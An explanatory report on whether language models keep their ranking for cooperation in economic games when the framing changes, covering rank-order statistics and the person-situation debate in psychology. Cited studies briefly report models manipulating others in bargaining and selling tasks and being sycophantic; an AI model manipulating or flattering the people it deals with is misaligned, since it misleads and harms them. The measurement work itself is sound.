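# Do Some Language Models Stay More Cooperative Than Others When the Framing Changes?

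## What it means to call one model more cooperative than another

Companies increasingly deploy large language models as agents that negotiate, buy and plan for people, often opposite other such agents. Researchers study how these agents treat one another using simple games from economics, in which each player's earnings depend on everyone's choices. They count how often a model picks the cooperative option. This count depends heavily on how the game is described. A model may cooperate almost always when the game is described as a chat between friends, but almost never when it is described as a business meeting.

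That looks fatal for any claim that one model is more cooperative than another, but it need not be. Take three invented models and one game with two stories around it:

| Model | Cooperative choices, story about friends | Cooperative choices, story about rival firms |
|---|---|---|
| X | 92% | 54% |
| Y | 71% | 33% |
| Z | 38% | 6% |

Every rate falls sharply, so someone who had measured X only among friends would badly misjudge it among rival firms. Yet X still cooperates most and Z least, so "X is more cooperative than Y" holds in both columns. The question is whether real models also keep their order when a change of framing moves every model's rate. Framing here means the labels, story, wording, language or displayed numbers used to present a game while its payoff structure stays the same.

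### The games

Most of the evidence on cooperation comes from the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect without seeing the other's choice. *Playing repeated games with large language models*, by Akata, Schulz and colleagues, tests several models on a version in which two cooperators earn 8 points each and two defectors earn 5 each, while a lone defector earns 10 and the cooperator gets 0. A player earns more by defecting whatever the partner does, but two defectors do worse than two cooperators. Game theorists write the four payoffs as T (the temptation to defect alone), R (the reward for mutual cooperation), P (the punishment for mutual defection) and S (the sucker's payoff), and any game with T > R > P > S is a Prisoner's Dilemma.

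Swapping the last two payoffs in the Prisoner's Dilemma ordering gives Chicken, with T > R > S > P. Mutual aggression is now the worst outcome for both players, so each wants to be aggressive only if the other yields. In a Stag Hunt, cooperating together pays the most (for example, 10 each), playing safe pays less (5), and cooperating alone pays the least (0). Neither player gains by cheating a partner who cooperates, but a player who doubts that the partner will cooperate may still play safe.

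A public goods game extends the dilemma to a group. Suppose four players each hold 20 tokens and may put any number into a pot, which the experimenter multiplies by 1.6 and splits equally. A player who gives *c* tokens ends with 20 − *c* + 0.4 × (total contributions). Each token given adds 1.6 to the group's payout but returns only 0.4 to the giver, so each player earns the most by giving nothing and taking a share of what the others give.

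In the ultimatum game, a proposer offers a split of a sum, such as 10 dollars, and a responder accepts or rejects it. If the responder rejects it, both get nothing. A responder who cared only about money would accept any positive offer.

In a one-shot game, a model makes a single decision with no past moves to react to. In a repeated game, the same partners meet over several rounds and see each other's past moves, so they can retaliate or forgive. Akata and colleagues ran ten-round games and found that OpenAI's GPT-4 never cooperated again with a partner that had defected once, even though the partner cooperated in every later round. A cooperation rate from repeated play therefore reflects both the model's own tendency to cooperate and its reaction to its partner.

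Many studies use self-play, which pairs a model with another copy of itself. *GT-HarmBench* (Cobben, Huang and colleagues, 2026), a test set of 1,535 high-stakes stories, uses it because the scores then reflect only the model's own choices and because testing every pairing would be unwieldy (its 15 models would make 105 mixed pairs). But self-play misses the effect of mixing models, which made good outcomes 6 percentage points rarer on average in the same study. The most cooperative models bore most of that loss.

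### What the words measure

One model is more cooperative than another if it has a higher cooperation rate, which is the share of its choices that are the cooperative action in a given game and framing. The payoffs alone determine which action is cooperative. "Fair" refers to the share a proposer offers in the ultimatum game, or to the smallest offer a responder accepts. "Aggressive" refers to how often a model refuses to yield in Chicken, or picks the escalating option in a simulated conflict. These terms describe measured behaviour rather than character. A cooperation rate doesn't show whether a model chose the cooperative action by weighing the group's total earnings or by reproducing a familiar textbook answer.

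*Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (Han, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) gives a good reason not to infer a model's motives from its cooperation rate. It presents the Prisoner's Dilemma as a police interrogation in which the aim is to minimise penalties and cooperating means picking "Option B". Alibaba's Qwen3 picked that option 7% of the time after the instruction "You are cooperative" and 80% of the time after "You are selfish". Han and colleagues suggest the most likely explanation is that the story doesn't specify whether a cooperative suspect cooperates with their partner in crime or with the police.

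A cooperation rate can also reflect response bias, a tendency to choose a certain label or position regardless of the question. Robinson and Burden (2025), in *Framing the Game*, showed models every story twice, with the letters A and B swapped between the two options. This swap alone changed the decision in 15% of cases for Meta's Llama 3.3 and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and in 21% for OpenAI's GPT-4o. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) guards against this by drawing one of six neutral letter pairs for each trial, such as J and F or Q and X, and reshuffling the options every round. A preference for a particular letter then averages out instead of being counted as cooperation.

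### What may change and what has to stay fixed

Renaming the actions is the smallest reframing, and it can have a large effect. In *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models* (2026), the larger models cooperated at or near 100% of the time when the options were named Cooperate and Defect. When the options were named Circle and Square instead, all four models tested mixed the two erratically.

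Other studies change the story. Robinson and Burden had a model write a hundred different stories for each combination of topic, real or imaginary world, and relationship between the players, from 5th-century politics among allies to sport among enemies. Cobben and colleagues gave models a story alone, the story with numerical payoffs, or only the payoffs. Han and colleagues ran their game in five languages and multiplied every penalty by factors from 0.01 to 1,000 to make the stakes look trivial or enormous. They also added personas, the one-line instructions to be cooperative or selfish. A persona is a borderline case of framing because it leaves the payoffs alone but tells the model what sort of player to be.

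What must survive all this is the game. Mousavi Davoudi, Gharagozlou and colleagues (2026), in *Same Game, Different Story*, make the requirement exact. A framing is payoff-equivalent if some one-to-one translation of the action names recovers the original payoff table:

u′(ℓ₁(a₁), ℓ₂(a₂)) = u(a₁, a₂)

for each player and every pair of actions, where u is a player's payoff in the original game, u′ the payoff in the new framing, and ℓ₁ and ℓ₂ translate the two players' actions. Taken literally, this excludes a change of stakes, because the numbers differ. Han and colleagues rely on a standard result of decision theory to let it back in: multiplying all payoffs by the same positive constant alters no preference and no equilibrium.

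Some changes described as robustness checks alter the game itself. Akata and colleagues relabelled the options, turned points into dollars or coins, and added cover stories, all of which are reframings. They also tried longer games, which offer different strategic possibilities. *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory* (2025) compares a public goods game in English and Vietnamese, which is a change of framing, but it also varies the multiplier on the pot from 1.1 to 2.9, which changes what a contribution earns. Models gave more as the multiplier rose. This is a response to incentives and doesn't show whether the models are sensitive to presentation.

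A contradictory prompt can make it unclear which option is cooperative. Han and colleagues took their prompts from an earlier published framework and kept a flaw in them, which is that the Arabic and Chinese versions list penalties but set the goal of maximising a reward. In the English version, Option A carries a penalty of 6 if the partner chooses A and none if the partner chooses B, while Option B carries penalties of 10 and 2, so A is the selfish choice. If the same numbers are read as rewards, B gives more whatever the partner does, yet two players who choose A get 6 each and two who choose B get only 2. The game is still a Prisoner's Dilemma, but B, the cooperative choice in English, is now defection. Nobody knows whether each model treated the numbers as penalties or rewards. Han and colleagues sensibly treat the five languages as five separate stimuli.

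Stories without numbers carry a similar risk. Robinson and Burden withheld the payoffs from their stories to keep models from reciting a memorised answer. In their sample story, the heads of the International Monetary Fund and the World Bank choose between strict and flexible loan terms. A lone strict lender ends up frustrated, and two flexible lenders face serious trouble, but nothing in the text shows which outcome is worse. For a reader who thinks the shared trouble is worse, the game is Chicken. Cobben and colleagues checked for this problem. A program confirmed that the numbers behind 1,530 of their 1,535 stories had the right order, and two people who read 30 of the stories without numbers agreed on the type of game in 26.

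Even a story that translates a game faultlessly can change what a player has reason to expect. A story about friends, for example, suggests that the partner will cooperate. In a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma, this gives a self-interested player no reason to change its choice, because defecting gives a higher payoff whatever the partner does. In a Stag Hunt, it does give the player a reason to cooperate, because cooperating is the best choice if the partner is likely to cooperate too. A change in behavior between stories is therefore harder to dismiss as suggestibility in a Stag Hunt than in a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma.

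### Same behaviour, or same order

The demanding standard is within-model invariance, which requires a model to make each choice at the same rate in every framing. Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues score it from 0 to 1 by subtracting from 1 the largest distance between a model's choice frequencies in any two framings, so a score of 1 means the frequencies are identical in all of them. All three invented models fail this standard. Passing is not necessarily a good sign, as the paper points out, because a model that ignores the game entirely also behaves the same in every framing.

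Rank-order stability requires only that models keep the same order from one framing to another. Invariance guarantees this, but the order can also hold when every model's rate changes. Rank-order stability is therefore compatible with a mean-level change (a shift in the average rate of all models) of any size. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025) provides a small example. It described a public goods game in technical language in one version and as a community project in the other. Llama 3.3 gave about 94% of its tokens in both. With o1-mini, an OpenAI model trained to reason at length before answering, the share of free riders fell from 69% in the technical version to 46% in the community version, but o1-mini was still far less cooperative than Llama. The order therefore held even though o1-mini was not invariant, but two models would keep the same order by chance half the time.

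The weaker standard can fail too, because a change of framing can affect models by different amounts. Y leads Z by 33 points in the friends' story. If switching to rival firms lowered Y by 60 points and Z by only 10, Y would land at 11% and Z at 28%. In a crossover like this, one model is more cooperative than another in one framing and less cooperative in the next. It happens whenever the two models' shifts differ by more than the initial gap between them, in favor of the model that started behind.

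Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues report cooperation rates in which a change of framing reversed the whole ranking of three models. When the Prisoner's Dilemma was framed as a business meeting, GPT-3.5 cooperated 9% of the time, Meta's LLaMA-2 3% and GPT-4 never. When it was framed as a conversation between friends, GPT-3.5 cooperated 32% of the time, LLaMA-2 91% and GPT-4 99%. GPT-3.5 was the most invariant of the three by the paper's own score, and it fell from first to last mainly because the other two models' rates rose much more.

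That evidence is weak in places. The models are old, the rates are read from charts in a 2024 study by Nunzio Lorè and Babak Heydari, and the business figures are all so close to zero that small differences decide the ranking. In the Stag Hunt, with the same models and the same two stories, GPT-3.5 came last both times by a wide margin. The newer models Robinson and Burden tested show a milder version of the problem. Llama cooperated least in stories about American business, at 30% against 38% for Claude and 43% for GPT-4o, and nominally most in stories about 21st-century world politics, at 75% against 74% for Claude and 70% for GPT-4o. The margins of error overlap in the political stories, so the models may be tied there, with no crossover.

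A firm that wants a cooperative negotiating agent cannot test every framing the agent will meet. If the order of models is stable across framings, the firm can test a few, pick the most cooperative model, and expect it to stay ahead in the untested ones. The firm still could not predict how often that model will cooperate or how far ahead of the others it will be. X's 54% cooperation rate in the rival-firms framing, for example, would be too low for a buyer who needs 80%. The most cooperative model is also not always the best choice, since a model that cooperates with everyone is easy to exploit.

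If the order changes with the framing, a published ranking has little value outside the framing that produced it, and the firm has to run its own tests in conditions close to its own use. In practice, models with similar scores will probably swap places while those with very different scores keep theirs, so the question of whether the order is stable will rarely have a simple yes or no answer.

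## How the stability of an order is defined and measured

Personality psychologists also separate rank-order stability from mean-level change, because people may keep their ranks while the sample's average rises or falls (*Key insights from studies on the stability of personality disorders*). A third notion, ipsative stability, concerns the order of several traits within one person. In *Stick to your Role!* (Kovač, Portelas and colleagues, 2024), the rank-order question is whether Jack always values tradition more than Jane does, and the ipsative question is whether Jack always values tradition more than benevolence.

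Suppose that the three invented models X, Y and Z also act as proposers in the ultimatum game, in the same two stories as before:

| Model | Cooperates, friends | Cooperates, rival firms | Offers an even split, friends | Offers an even split, rival firms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 92% | 54% | 80% | 70% |
| Y | 71% | 33% | 60% | 50% |
| Z | 38% | 6% | 30% | 20% |

Both behaviours are rarer among rival firms than among friends, which is a mean-level change. X still shows each behaviour most often and Z least often, so rank-order stability holds. Ipsative stability fails because, among friends, every model cooperates more often than it splits evenly, while among rival firms it cooperates less often than it splits evenly.

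The ranking of models can also reverse while each model's own ordering of behaviours stays the same. Two models might each cooperate more often than they split evenly in both stories, but the one that does both more often among friends might do both less often among rival firms. The claim that X is more cooperative than Y is about rank order, while the claim that X is more cooperative than it is fair is ipsative, meaning that it compares behaviours within one model. The ipsative claim is shaky because rates from two different games have no natural common scale.

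### Which effects can reorder models

The rate of model m in framing f is the sum of five parts:

y(m,f) = μ + α(m) + β(f) + γ(m,f) + ε(m,f)

The grand mean μ is the average over all models and framings. The model effect α(m) is how far a model's average lies above or below the grand mean, and the framing effect β(f) is the same difference for a framing. The model-by-framing interaction γ(m,f) is how much more or less a model cooperates in a framing than expected from those averages. *Four types of change and self‐other agreement on change in personality traits* lists its counterpart in personality research, individual differences in change. The noise ε(m,f) is chance variation from the finite number of runs.

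Subtracting model b's rate from model a's in the same framing cancels the grand mean and the framing effect:

y(a,f) − y(b,f) = [α(a) − α(b)] + [γ(a,f) − γ(b,f)] + [ε(a,f) − ε(b,f)]

A framing effect therefore cannot reorder models, however large it is. Only the interaction and the noise can.

The invented cooperation rates have a grand mean of 49%. The story about friends adds 18 points, and the one about rival firms subtracts 18. X averages 24 points above the grand mean, Y 3 above and Z 27 below. Adding these story and model effects to the grand mean predicts all six rates to within 2 points, so the interaction is far too small to change the order.

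The rates that Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues report for three older models look very different when split in the same way (the split is this report's calculation). The grand mean is 39%, and the framing effect is 35 points down for the business meeting and 35 up for the conversation between friends. GPT-3.5 averages 18.5 points below the grand mean, but the leftover part raises its rate by 23.5 points in the business meeting and lowers it by the same amount among friends. This leftover part is larger than any of the three model effects, and the models' ranking reverses between the two framings. Because there is only one rate per model and framing, separating interaction from noise requires knowing how many runs each rate is based on.

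If the effects of model and framing simply added together, with no interaction, GPT-3.5 would have to cooperate −14.5% of the time in the business meeting. Rates cannot fall below zero, so a framing that lowers every model's rate will narrow the gaps between the low ones and automatically produce some interaction. Such an interaction matters only if it changes the models' order.

Suppose one model cooperates 96% of the time in a story about friends and 80% in one about rival firms, while another drops from 60% to 20%. The first loses 16 percentage points and the second 40, and this difference is called an interaction. Statisticians often convert rates into log-odds, the logarithm of p/(1 − p), because that scale has no floor or ceiling. The first model's odds of cooperating fall from 24 to 4 and the second's from 1.5 to 0.25. Both fall by a factor of six, so both log-odds drop by 1.79 and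 there is no interaction on this scale. The models' order is the same on either scale, because log-odds rise with the rate.

*Additive and multiplicative probabilistic models of infant looking times* gives the general rule that some order-preserving change of scale can remove an interaction whose lines do not cross on a graph, but none can remove one whose lines do cross. The rule is safest for two models in two framings, since a single rescaling may not suit every cell of a larger table. *Choice of phenotype scale is critical in biobank-based G×E tests* explains the same distinction in genetics, where a gene that raises a trait in one environment and lowers it in another does so on every scale.

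Two models also interact on every scale when their scores move in opposite directions, even if they never swap places. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) measured how often models avoid sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear. On the same questions, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 16.8 points lower and Llama 4 scored 18.8 points higher when a program split each question among several calls to the model and combined the answers.

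A change in framing can widen the gaps between models without changing their order. Rank-based measures ignore this widening, but variance-based measures count it as an interaction between model and framing, so they can make the order look less stable than it is.

### Measuring agreement between rankings

Take five invented models in three framings, with each model's rank in brackets:

| Model | Friends | Rival firms | Payoff table only | Sum of ranks |
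|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 95% (1) | 52% (2) | 80% (1) | 4 |
| B | 88% (2) | 57% (1) | 55% (3) | 6 |
| C | 74% (3) | 30% (3) | 63% (2) | 8 |
| D | 60% (4) | 8% (5) | 35% (4) | 13 |
| E | 41% (5) | 12% (4) | 22% (5) | 14 |

The Spearman correlation compares two rankings through the difference d between each model's two ranks. For n models without ties,

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / [n(n² − 1)]

Spearman's ρ is 1 for identical orders, −1 for opposite ones and about 0 for unrelated ones. Between the friends framing and the rival firms framing, A, B, D and E each move one place, so Σd² is 4 and ρ is 1 − 24/120 = 0.8. The same calculation gives 0.9 between the friends and payoff table framings, and 0.6 between the rival firms and payoff table framings. The average of the three is 0.77.

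Kendall's tau goes through the models pair by pair and asks whether both framings put the pair in the same order. Hardy and Kim (2026), in *Knowledge without Wisdom*, favour it for noisy data because it ignores how each rater uses the scale. With C pairs in the same order and D pairs in opposite orders,

τ = (C − D) / [n(n − 1)/2]

Five models make ten pairs. Between the friends and rival-firms framings, A swaps places with B and D with E, so τ is (8 − 2)/10 = 0.6. Each pair that reverses order is a crossover, which makes τ easy to interpret. A value of 0.6 means that 80% of pairs kept their order. τ is usually closer to zero than Spearman's ρ for the same data, so a τ from one study and a ρ from another are not comparable.

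Kendall's W handles all k framings at once. It adds up each model's ranks and asks how widely the sums spread, compared with the spread that perfect agreement would produce:

W = 12S / [k²(n³ − n)]

Here S is the sum of squared distances between each model's rank sum and the average rank sum. In the table the average is 9, the distances are −5, −3, −1, 4 and 5, and S is 76. W is therefore 912/1080, or 0.84. Legendre (2005), in *Species Associations*, gives the link between W and the average Spearman correlation over all pairs of rankings:

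average ρ = (kW − 1) / (k − 1)

For the example this is (3 × 0.844 − 1)/2 = 0.77, which matches the average worked out above.

The link also shows why W can make an unstable order look stable. When rankings are unrelated, the average ρ is about 0 but W is about 1/k, which is 0.5 for two framings and 0.33 for three. *Can LLMs Refuse Questions They Do Not Know?* (2025), which uses W to judge how stable model rankings are, describes a W of 0 as essentially random. That is wrong when there are few rankings, because W is 0 only if the rankings cancel out exactly, as two opposite orders do. Readers therefore need to know the number of framings to interpret W.

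*Manipulation Is Task-Dependent* (Zaman, Nordby and Heiding, 2026) ranked six models by how often they manipulated others in each of five tasks, including bargaining, debating and selling. The average ρ over the ten pairs of tasks was 0.055. Using the formula, this converts to a W of 0.24 (calculated for this report), only slightly above the 0.20 that unrelated rankings would give.

Tied models each get the average of the ranks they would have filled. Both of Kendall's statistics have a correction for ties, which matters most when several models never cooperate. For W, the denominator becomes k²(n³ − n) − kT, where T is the sum of t³ − t over every group of t tied models. For tau, the denominator becomes √[(C + D + T₁)(C + D + T₂)], where T₁ and T₂ count the pairs tied in only the first or only the second ranking.

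To test whether W could be due to chance, Legendre randomly shuffles the ranks within each framing, recomputes W, and repeats this thousands of times. The share of shuffles that give a W at least as high as the observed one is the probability of getting such a value by chance. For the five invented models, it is about one in a hundred. In Legendre's simulations, this method worked better than the textbook chi-square test, which too often misses real agreement when there are few rankings. Shuffling only one framing at a time also helps to find a framing that disagrees with the rest.

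*State of What Art?* (Mizrahi, Kaplan and colleagues, 2024) reworded the instructions for each of 25 language and reasoning tasks in roughly 200 ways, ranked up to sixteen models by accuracy under each wording, and used W to measure how well the rankings agreed. W ranged from 0.27 for the least stable task to 0.87 for the most stable. With so many wordings, the chance level of W is close to zero, so these values are nearly the same as average Spearman correlations. The result shows that paraphrasing alone can disturb an order, although the models date from 2023 or earlier and the scores measure skill rather than cooperation.

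Mizrahi and colleagues also report that 15 of the 25 tasks had at least one pair of wordings with a negative tau. But 200 wordings make 19,900 pairs, and the worst of that many is likely to show poor agreement even when the order is fairly stable.

### Keeping the size of the gaps

Ranks treat a lead of 1 point like a lead of 40. The intraclass correlation keeps the size of the gaps by asking how much of the variance in rates comes from lasting differences between models. It has two main forms:

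consistency = model variance / (model variance + leftover variance)

absolute agreement = model variance / (model variance + framing variance + leftover variance)

The leftover variance combines interaction and noise. For the cooperation rates of X, Y and Z, the usual estimates, in squared percentage points, are 654 for the model variance, 646 for the framing variance and 6 for the leftover variance. These give a consistency of 0.99 and an absolute agreement of 0.50. Consistency matters to a buyer who wants the most cooperative of the three models, and absolute agreement matters to one who needs a particular cooperation rate.

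Generalizability theory extends this to several sources of error at once, and shows how much each would shrink with more testing. Kishore (2026), in *How many prompts, models, and runs?*, explains it for essay-like answers that language models grade. Relative error contains only the components that can change the rank order. Absolute error adds the components that shift every score up or down together. To apply the theory here, models take the place of the graded answers and framings take the place of the grading conditions. With k framings and r runs in each, the relative coefficient is

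model variance / [model variance + interaction variance/k + noise variance/(k × r)]

The absolute coefficient has one more term in the denominator, framing variance/k.

Suppose the model variance is 0.02, which means that models' true averages typically differ from the grand mean by 14 points. Let the interaction variance be 0.03 (typically 17 points) and the noise variance of a single choice 0.20. The last figure is realistic, because one yes-or-no choice with probability p has a variance of p(1 − p), which is never above 0.25. The formula then gives:

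| Framings | Runs in each | Choices per model | Relative coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 20 | 0.33 |
| 1 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 0.40 |
| 5 | 4 | 20 | 0.56 |
| 20 | 1 | 20 | 0.63 |
| 5 | 20 | 100 | 0.71 |
| 20 | 20 | 400 | 0.91 |

Twenty runs spread over five framings are more useful than a thousand runs in one framing, because adding runs reduces only the noise, while adding framings also reduces the interaction between model and framing. Kishore's example with simulated grades shows the same pattern. Repeated runs of one setup agreed closely, at 0.93, but the coefficient for a single grade was only 0.74 once other prompts and grading models counted as sources of error. Five runs raised it to 0.78, while four calls spread over two prompts and two grading models raised it to 0.88.

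The coefficient is roughly the expected correlation between the models' averages over one set of framings and their averages over another set of the same size. It is a much weaker guide to how the models compare in any single framing. In the example, even an average over infinitely many framings would correlate only about 0.63 (the square root of 0.40) with the models' true rates in one new framing. Models can therefore change places often in individual framings even when their overall ranking is reproducible. The single-framing figure matters more to a firm that plans to use an agent in one kind of negotiation.

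Gringras estimated a relative coefficient for comparing five models across four safety benchmarks and four ways of running each model, from direct questioning to larger programs built around it. The coefficient was 0.25, with a 95% interval from 0.00 to 0.88. With only five models, the estimate was too imprecise to tell whether the ranking was worthless or very good. Tripling the benchmarks and doubling the ways of running the models was projected to raise the coefficient to 0.51.

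Most of the instability in that study came from the benchmarks, but moving from a test of bias to a test of truthfulness is a much bigger change than telling a game as a different story. Changing the program around the model is more like changing the framing. In the full data of about 60,000 answers from six models, differences in how the models reacted to those programs explained 0.5% of the variation in scores, a third as much as the average differences between models. Differences in how the models scored across benchmarks explained 1.9%, more than the average differences.

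### Too few runs

With 20 runs each, a model whose true cooperation rate is 50% will have a higher observed rate than one whose true rate is 60% about 21% of the time, and will tie with it about 10% of the time. If ties are settled by a coin toss, the two models will be ranked in the wrong order in roughly a quarter of tests. Reducing that error rate to 5% takes about 130 runs per model.

The problem is worse when comparing two framings. Suppose two models have true rates of 50% and 60% in both framings, so their order is stable. With 20 runs per model and framing, the two measured orders will still disagree about 38% of the time (2 × 0.26 × 0.74). So a crossover between two models with similar rates is weak evidence that their order changed, and noise on average makes a stable order look less stable than it is.

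Charles Spearman's correction for noise tries to undo this by dividing the observed correlation by the square root of the product of the two measurements' reliabilities:

corrected ρ = observed ρ / √(r₁ × r₂)

A study can estimate each reliability by splitting the test items in half and checking how closely the models' results on the two halves match. With reliabilities of 0.7 and 0.8, correcting for unreliability raises an observed ρ of 0.50 to 0.67. The corrected value is an estimate and can exceed 1 when reliabilities are low.

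Dementaviciute, Vaitonyte and De Bie (2026), in *LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation*, used it to find out why tests of persuasiveness disagree. They ran nine published tests on the same fifteen models. Eight of the tests had a reliability of at least 0.8, but the average ρ between those eight was only 0.25. Even if each had a reliability of exactly 0.8, the correction would raise that average to no more than 0.31. Noise cannot explain the disagreement, so the tests really do rank the models differently.

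### Too few models, or too many relatives

Three models can be ranked in six ways, so a second framing will reproduce the first framing's order by chance one time in six. The chance falls to one in 24 for four models and one in 120 for five. With three models, ρ can only be 1, 0.5, −0.5 or −1, and unrelated rankings give 0.5 or more half the time. A perfect correlation across three models is therefore weaker evidence of a stable order than a correlation of 0.8 across fifteen.

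When the true correlation is near zero, the standard error of ρ is about 1/√(n − 1), which is 0.27 for fifteen models and 0.45 for six. Dementaviciute and colleagues chose fifteen partly for this reason, and they cite earlier advice to use at least ten. Zaman and colleagues tested six models, which is too few to interpret the correlation between any one pair of tasks. Their lowest correlation, −0.60 between a debate and a public goods game, could easily have occurred by chance. Their average over ten pairs has a smaller standard error, about 0.14 if the rankings are unrelated.

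The choice of models matters as much as their number. In the worked example, the average ρ is 0.77 over all five models but only 0.17 for A, B and C alone, because most of the stability comes from the wide gap between those three and the other two. Adding a few very uncooperative models to a study will raise almost any measure of rank-order stability without helping a buyer choose among the most cooperative ones. Dementaviciute and colleagues use a jackknife, which recomputes the result with each model left out in turn, to check whether it depends on any single model.

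Models from one family are not independent cases either, because they often share training data and methods, and sometimes one is a modified copy of another. Mizrahi and colleagues tested sixteen models built on five base models. Seven of the sixteen were built on Google's T5 and six on Meta's LLaMA.

Suppose a study covers two families of five models, and every model in one family cooperates more than every model in the other in all framings. Even if the order within each family changes at random between framings, ρ will average about 0.76. Ten unrelated models would reach that by chance less than 1% of the time. But the result rests on a single comparison between two families, which would come out the same way in two framings half the time by chance. Reporting the correlation within each family, or keeping only one model per family, would expose the problem.

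Models from different developers are still not fully independent. Hardy and Kim had sixteen leading models rate transcripts of primary school mathematics lessons, and the models agreed with one another much more than with expert human raters. They suggest this is because similar training data gave the models shared habits. If models also share habits in games, a study of many models provides less independent evidence than it would if the models were unrelated.

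### Which framings count

Most researchers pick their framings by hand, often because they expect a striking effect. The resulting correlation can be extended to untested framings only if the tested ones resemble a random sample from some larger set, and researchers have to define that set. Kishore warns of two opposite mistakes in defining it. Paraphrases that alter the task inflate the error that a real change of wording would cause, and near-identical paraphrases hide it. Ten versions of one business story, for example, are closer to one framing than to ten. Robinson and Burden's large set of generated stories is closer to a random sample, though a single model wrote them all.

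The coefficient depends on whether the claim covers framings in general or only the framings tested. In the example with five framings and 20 runs in each, it was 0.71 for framings in general. If the claim covers only those five, the coefficient rises to 0.93, because the interaction between model and framing is then part of the behavior being measured and no longer counts as error. Both figures are correct, but reporting 0.93 as if it applied to framings in general would overstate the stability of the order.

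A similar choice applies to models. A buyer comparing four products can treat them as fixed, while a researcher making a claim about language models in general treats the tested models as a sample, as Gringras does.

Confidence intervals have the same limit, since they cover only the sources of error that the analysis includes. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, shows that when an analysis counts the test items as a source of error but omits the choice of prompt and grading model, adding items narrows the interval without reducing the omitted error. The interval therefore misses the true value increasingly often as items are added. In two of Messing's applications, the usual standard errors were 53% to 70% too small.

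In a safety benchmark, the choice of grading model accounted for 44% of the error variance, and wording accounted for less than 0.5%. Cooperation rates usually need no grader, since a program can read off the chosen option, and changing the story is a bigger intervention than changing the wording. The effect of framing in cooperation games therefore has to be measured in the games themselves.

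## What research on people says about stable differences

Psychologists spent decades arguing over whether people have lasting characters or mostly respond to their situation. The dispute depended on the same distinction between a constant rate and a stable order. It also produced a lot of data on people playing the Prisoner's Dilemma and similar games.

### Why a trait allows behaviour to vary

A talkative person says little at a funeral, and a quiet one may chat at a wedding. We still consider the first person more talkative because they would probably say more than the second at either event.

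Gordon Allport, who helped found the study of traits in the 1930s, held that one tendency can produce different acts in different situations, as Zhang, Wang and Su (2026) explain in *From Representations to Behaviors*. An agreeable person might offer reassurance in one situation and a compromise in another. A later theory, which Harry and Feng (2026) describe in *Personas Are Not People*, treats a trait as a spread of behaviour around a level that is stable for each person. When two people's spreads overlap heavily, the person who is less sociable on average will often be the more sociable one at a given moment.

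People can have stable traits even though hardly anyone behaves the same way all the time. Harry and Feng report that most of the variation in trait-related behaviour occurs within persons, not between them. The size of that share is hard to measure. In *Beyond Fixed Psychological Personas*, Harry, Ngong and colleagues (2026) took three posts from each of 1,667 Reddit users and had GPT-4o fill in personality questionnaires as if it had written the posts. Lasting differences between users accounted for only 26–28% of the variance. But the two methods they used to prepare the posts for scoring barely agreed on which posts showed more of a given trait (the average correlation was 0.06), so much of the apparent variation within persons may be measurement error.

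### The person-situation debate

In the 1920s Hugh Hartshorne and Mark May gave about 11,000 American schoolchildren chances to cheat, lie and steal, apparently without risk of being caught. Children who cheated in one way were only slightly more likely to misbehave in another, and scores on two different tests correlated at about 0.2 on average. If scores are roughly bell-shaped, the more honest of two children on one test is also the more honest on another about 56% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Hartshorne and May concluded that honesty is a collection of specific habits rather than a single trait.

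Walter Mischel's *Personality and Assessment* (1968) turned such findings into a general criticism of traits. Mischel argued that behaviour in one situation rarely correlates above 0.3 with behaviour in another, and that personality questionnaires predict behaviour no better. A correlation of 0.3 accounts for only 9% of the variance. Mischel accepted that people differ, but thought broad traits were a poor guide to what someone will do in a particular situation.

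Seymour Epstein replied in 1979 that critics expected too much of single acts. In one of his studies, students kept daily records of their feelings and behaviour for about a month. One day predicted another poorly, but averages over two weeks' worth of days often correlated with each other at 0.8 or more. A single act depends on many passing influences, which largely cancel out in an average. By the formula given earlier for averaging over framings, if single acts correlate at 0.2 with one another, the average of 16 acts has a reliability of 0.8.

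Rushton, Brainerd and Pressley (1983) applied this argument to 12 areas of research on child development, including the consistency of moral character, where low correlations had led others to doubt that what they were studying existed. Hartshorne and May's own data support the argument. Their five tests of helpfulness correlated at only about 0.2 with one another, but children's combined scores on all five correlated at 0.61 with their reputations among teachers and classmates.

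Epstein's result has a limit that matters for language models. Averaging over many days can show that a person behaves consistently in the kinds of situation those days contain, but it doesn't show that the person keeps the same rank relative to other people in other kinds. Mischel and Philip Peake made this point in 1982 with data on conscientiousness among Carleton College students, including how they attended class and whether they kept their notes tidy. Averaging repeated observations of the same behaviour raised its correlation over time from 0.29 to 0.65, but the correlation between different behaviours rose only from 0.08 to 0.13.

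Defenders of traits can answer that researchers should also average over situations. This works in principle, but at a correlation of 0.13 it takes about 27 situations to reach a reliability of 0.8. Researchers could use such an average to predict fairly well who is more conscientious overall, but it would help them very little in predicting who will hand in a particular essay on time. Both sides were partly right because they were predicting different things.

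Mischel and Yuichi Shoda later proposed that some of the variation across situations is part of a person's character. With Jack Wright, they observed children at a summer camp for six weeks and recorded what each child did when, for instance, a peer teased the child or an adult gave a warning. Of two children who were equally aggressive on average, one might lash out at adults who gave warnings but give in to threatening peers, while the other did the reverse. Many of these if-then profiles reappeared in separate sets of observations of the same child. The children's ranking on a given behavior also changed less between psychologically similar situations.

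An if-then profile is an interaction between person and situation that repeats. A language model would have one if it reliably cooperated more than other models in stories about allies and less than they did in stories about business. One story of each kind is not enough to show this pattern, because the reversal might be specific to one of those stories. Researchers would need to test several stories of each kind and find the same reversal in most of them. A buyer could then use the reversal to choose between models instead of treating it as a failure of the ranking.

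### The Wall Street Game and the Community Game

*The Name of the Game* (Liberman, Samuels and Ross, 2004) is the closest human precedent for the experiments on models. The researchers changed only the name of a Prisoner's Dilemma and compared the name's effect with what acquaintances expected of each player.

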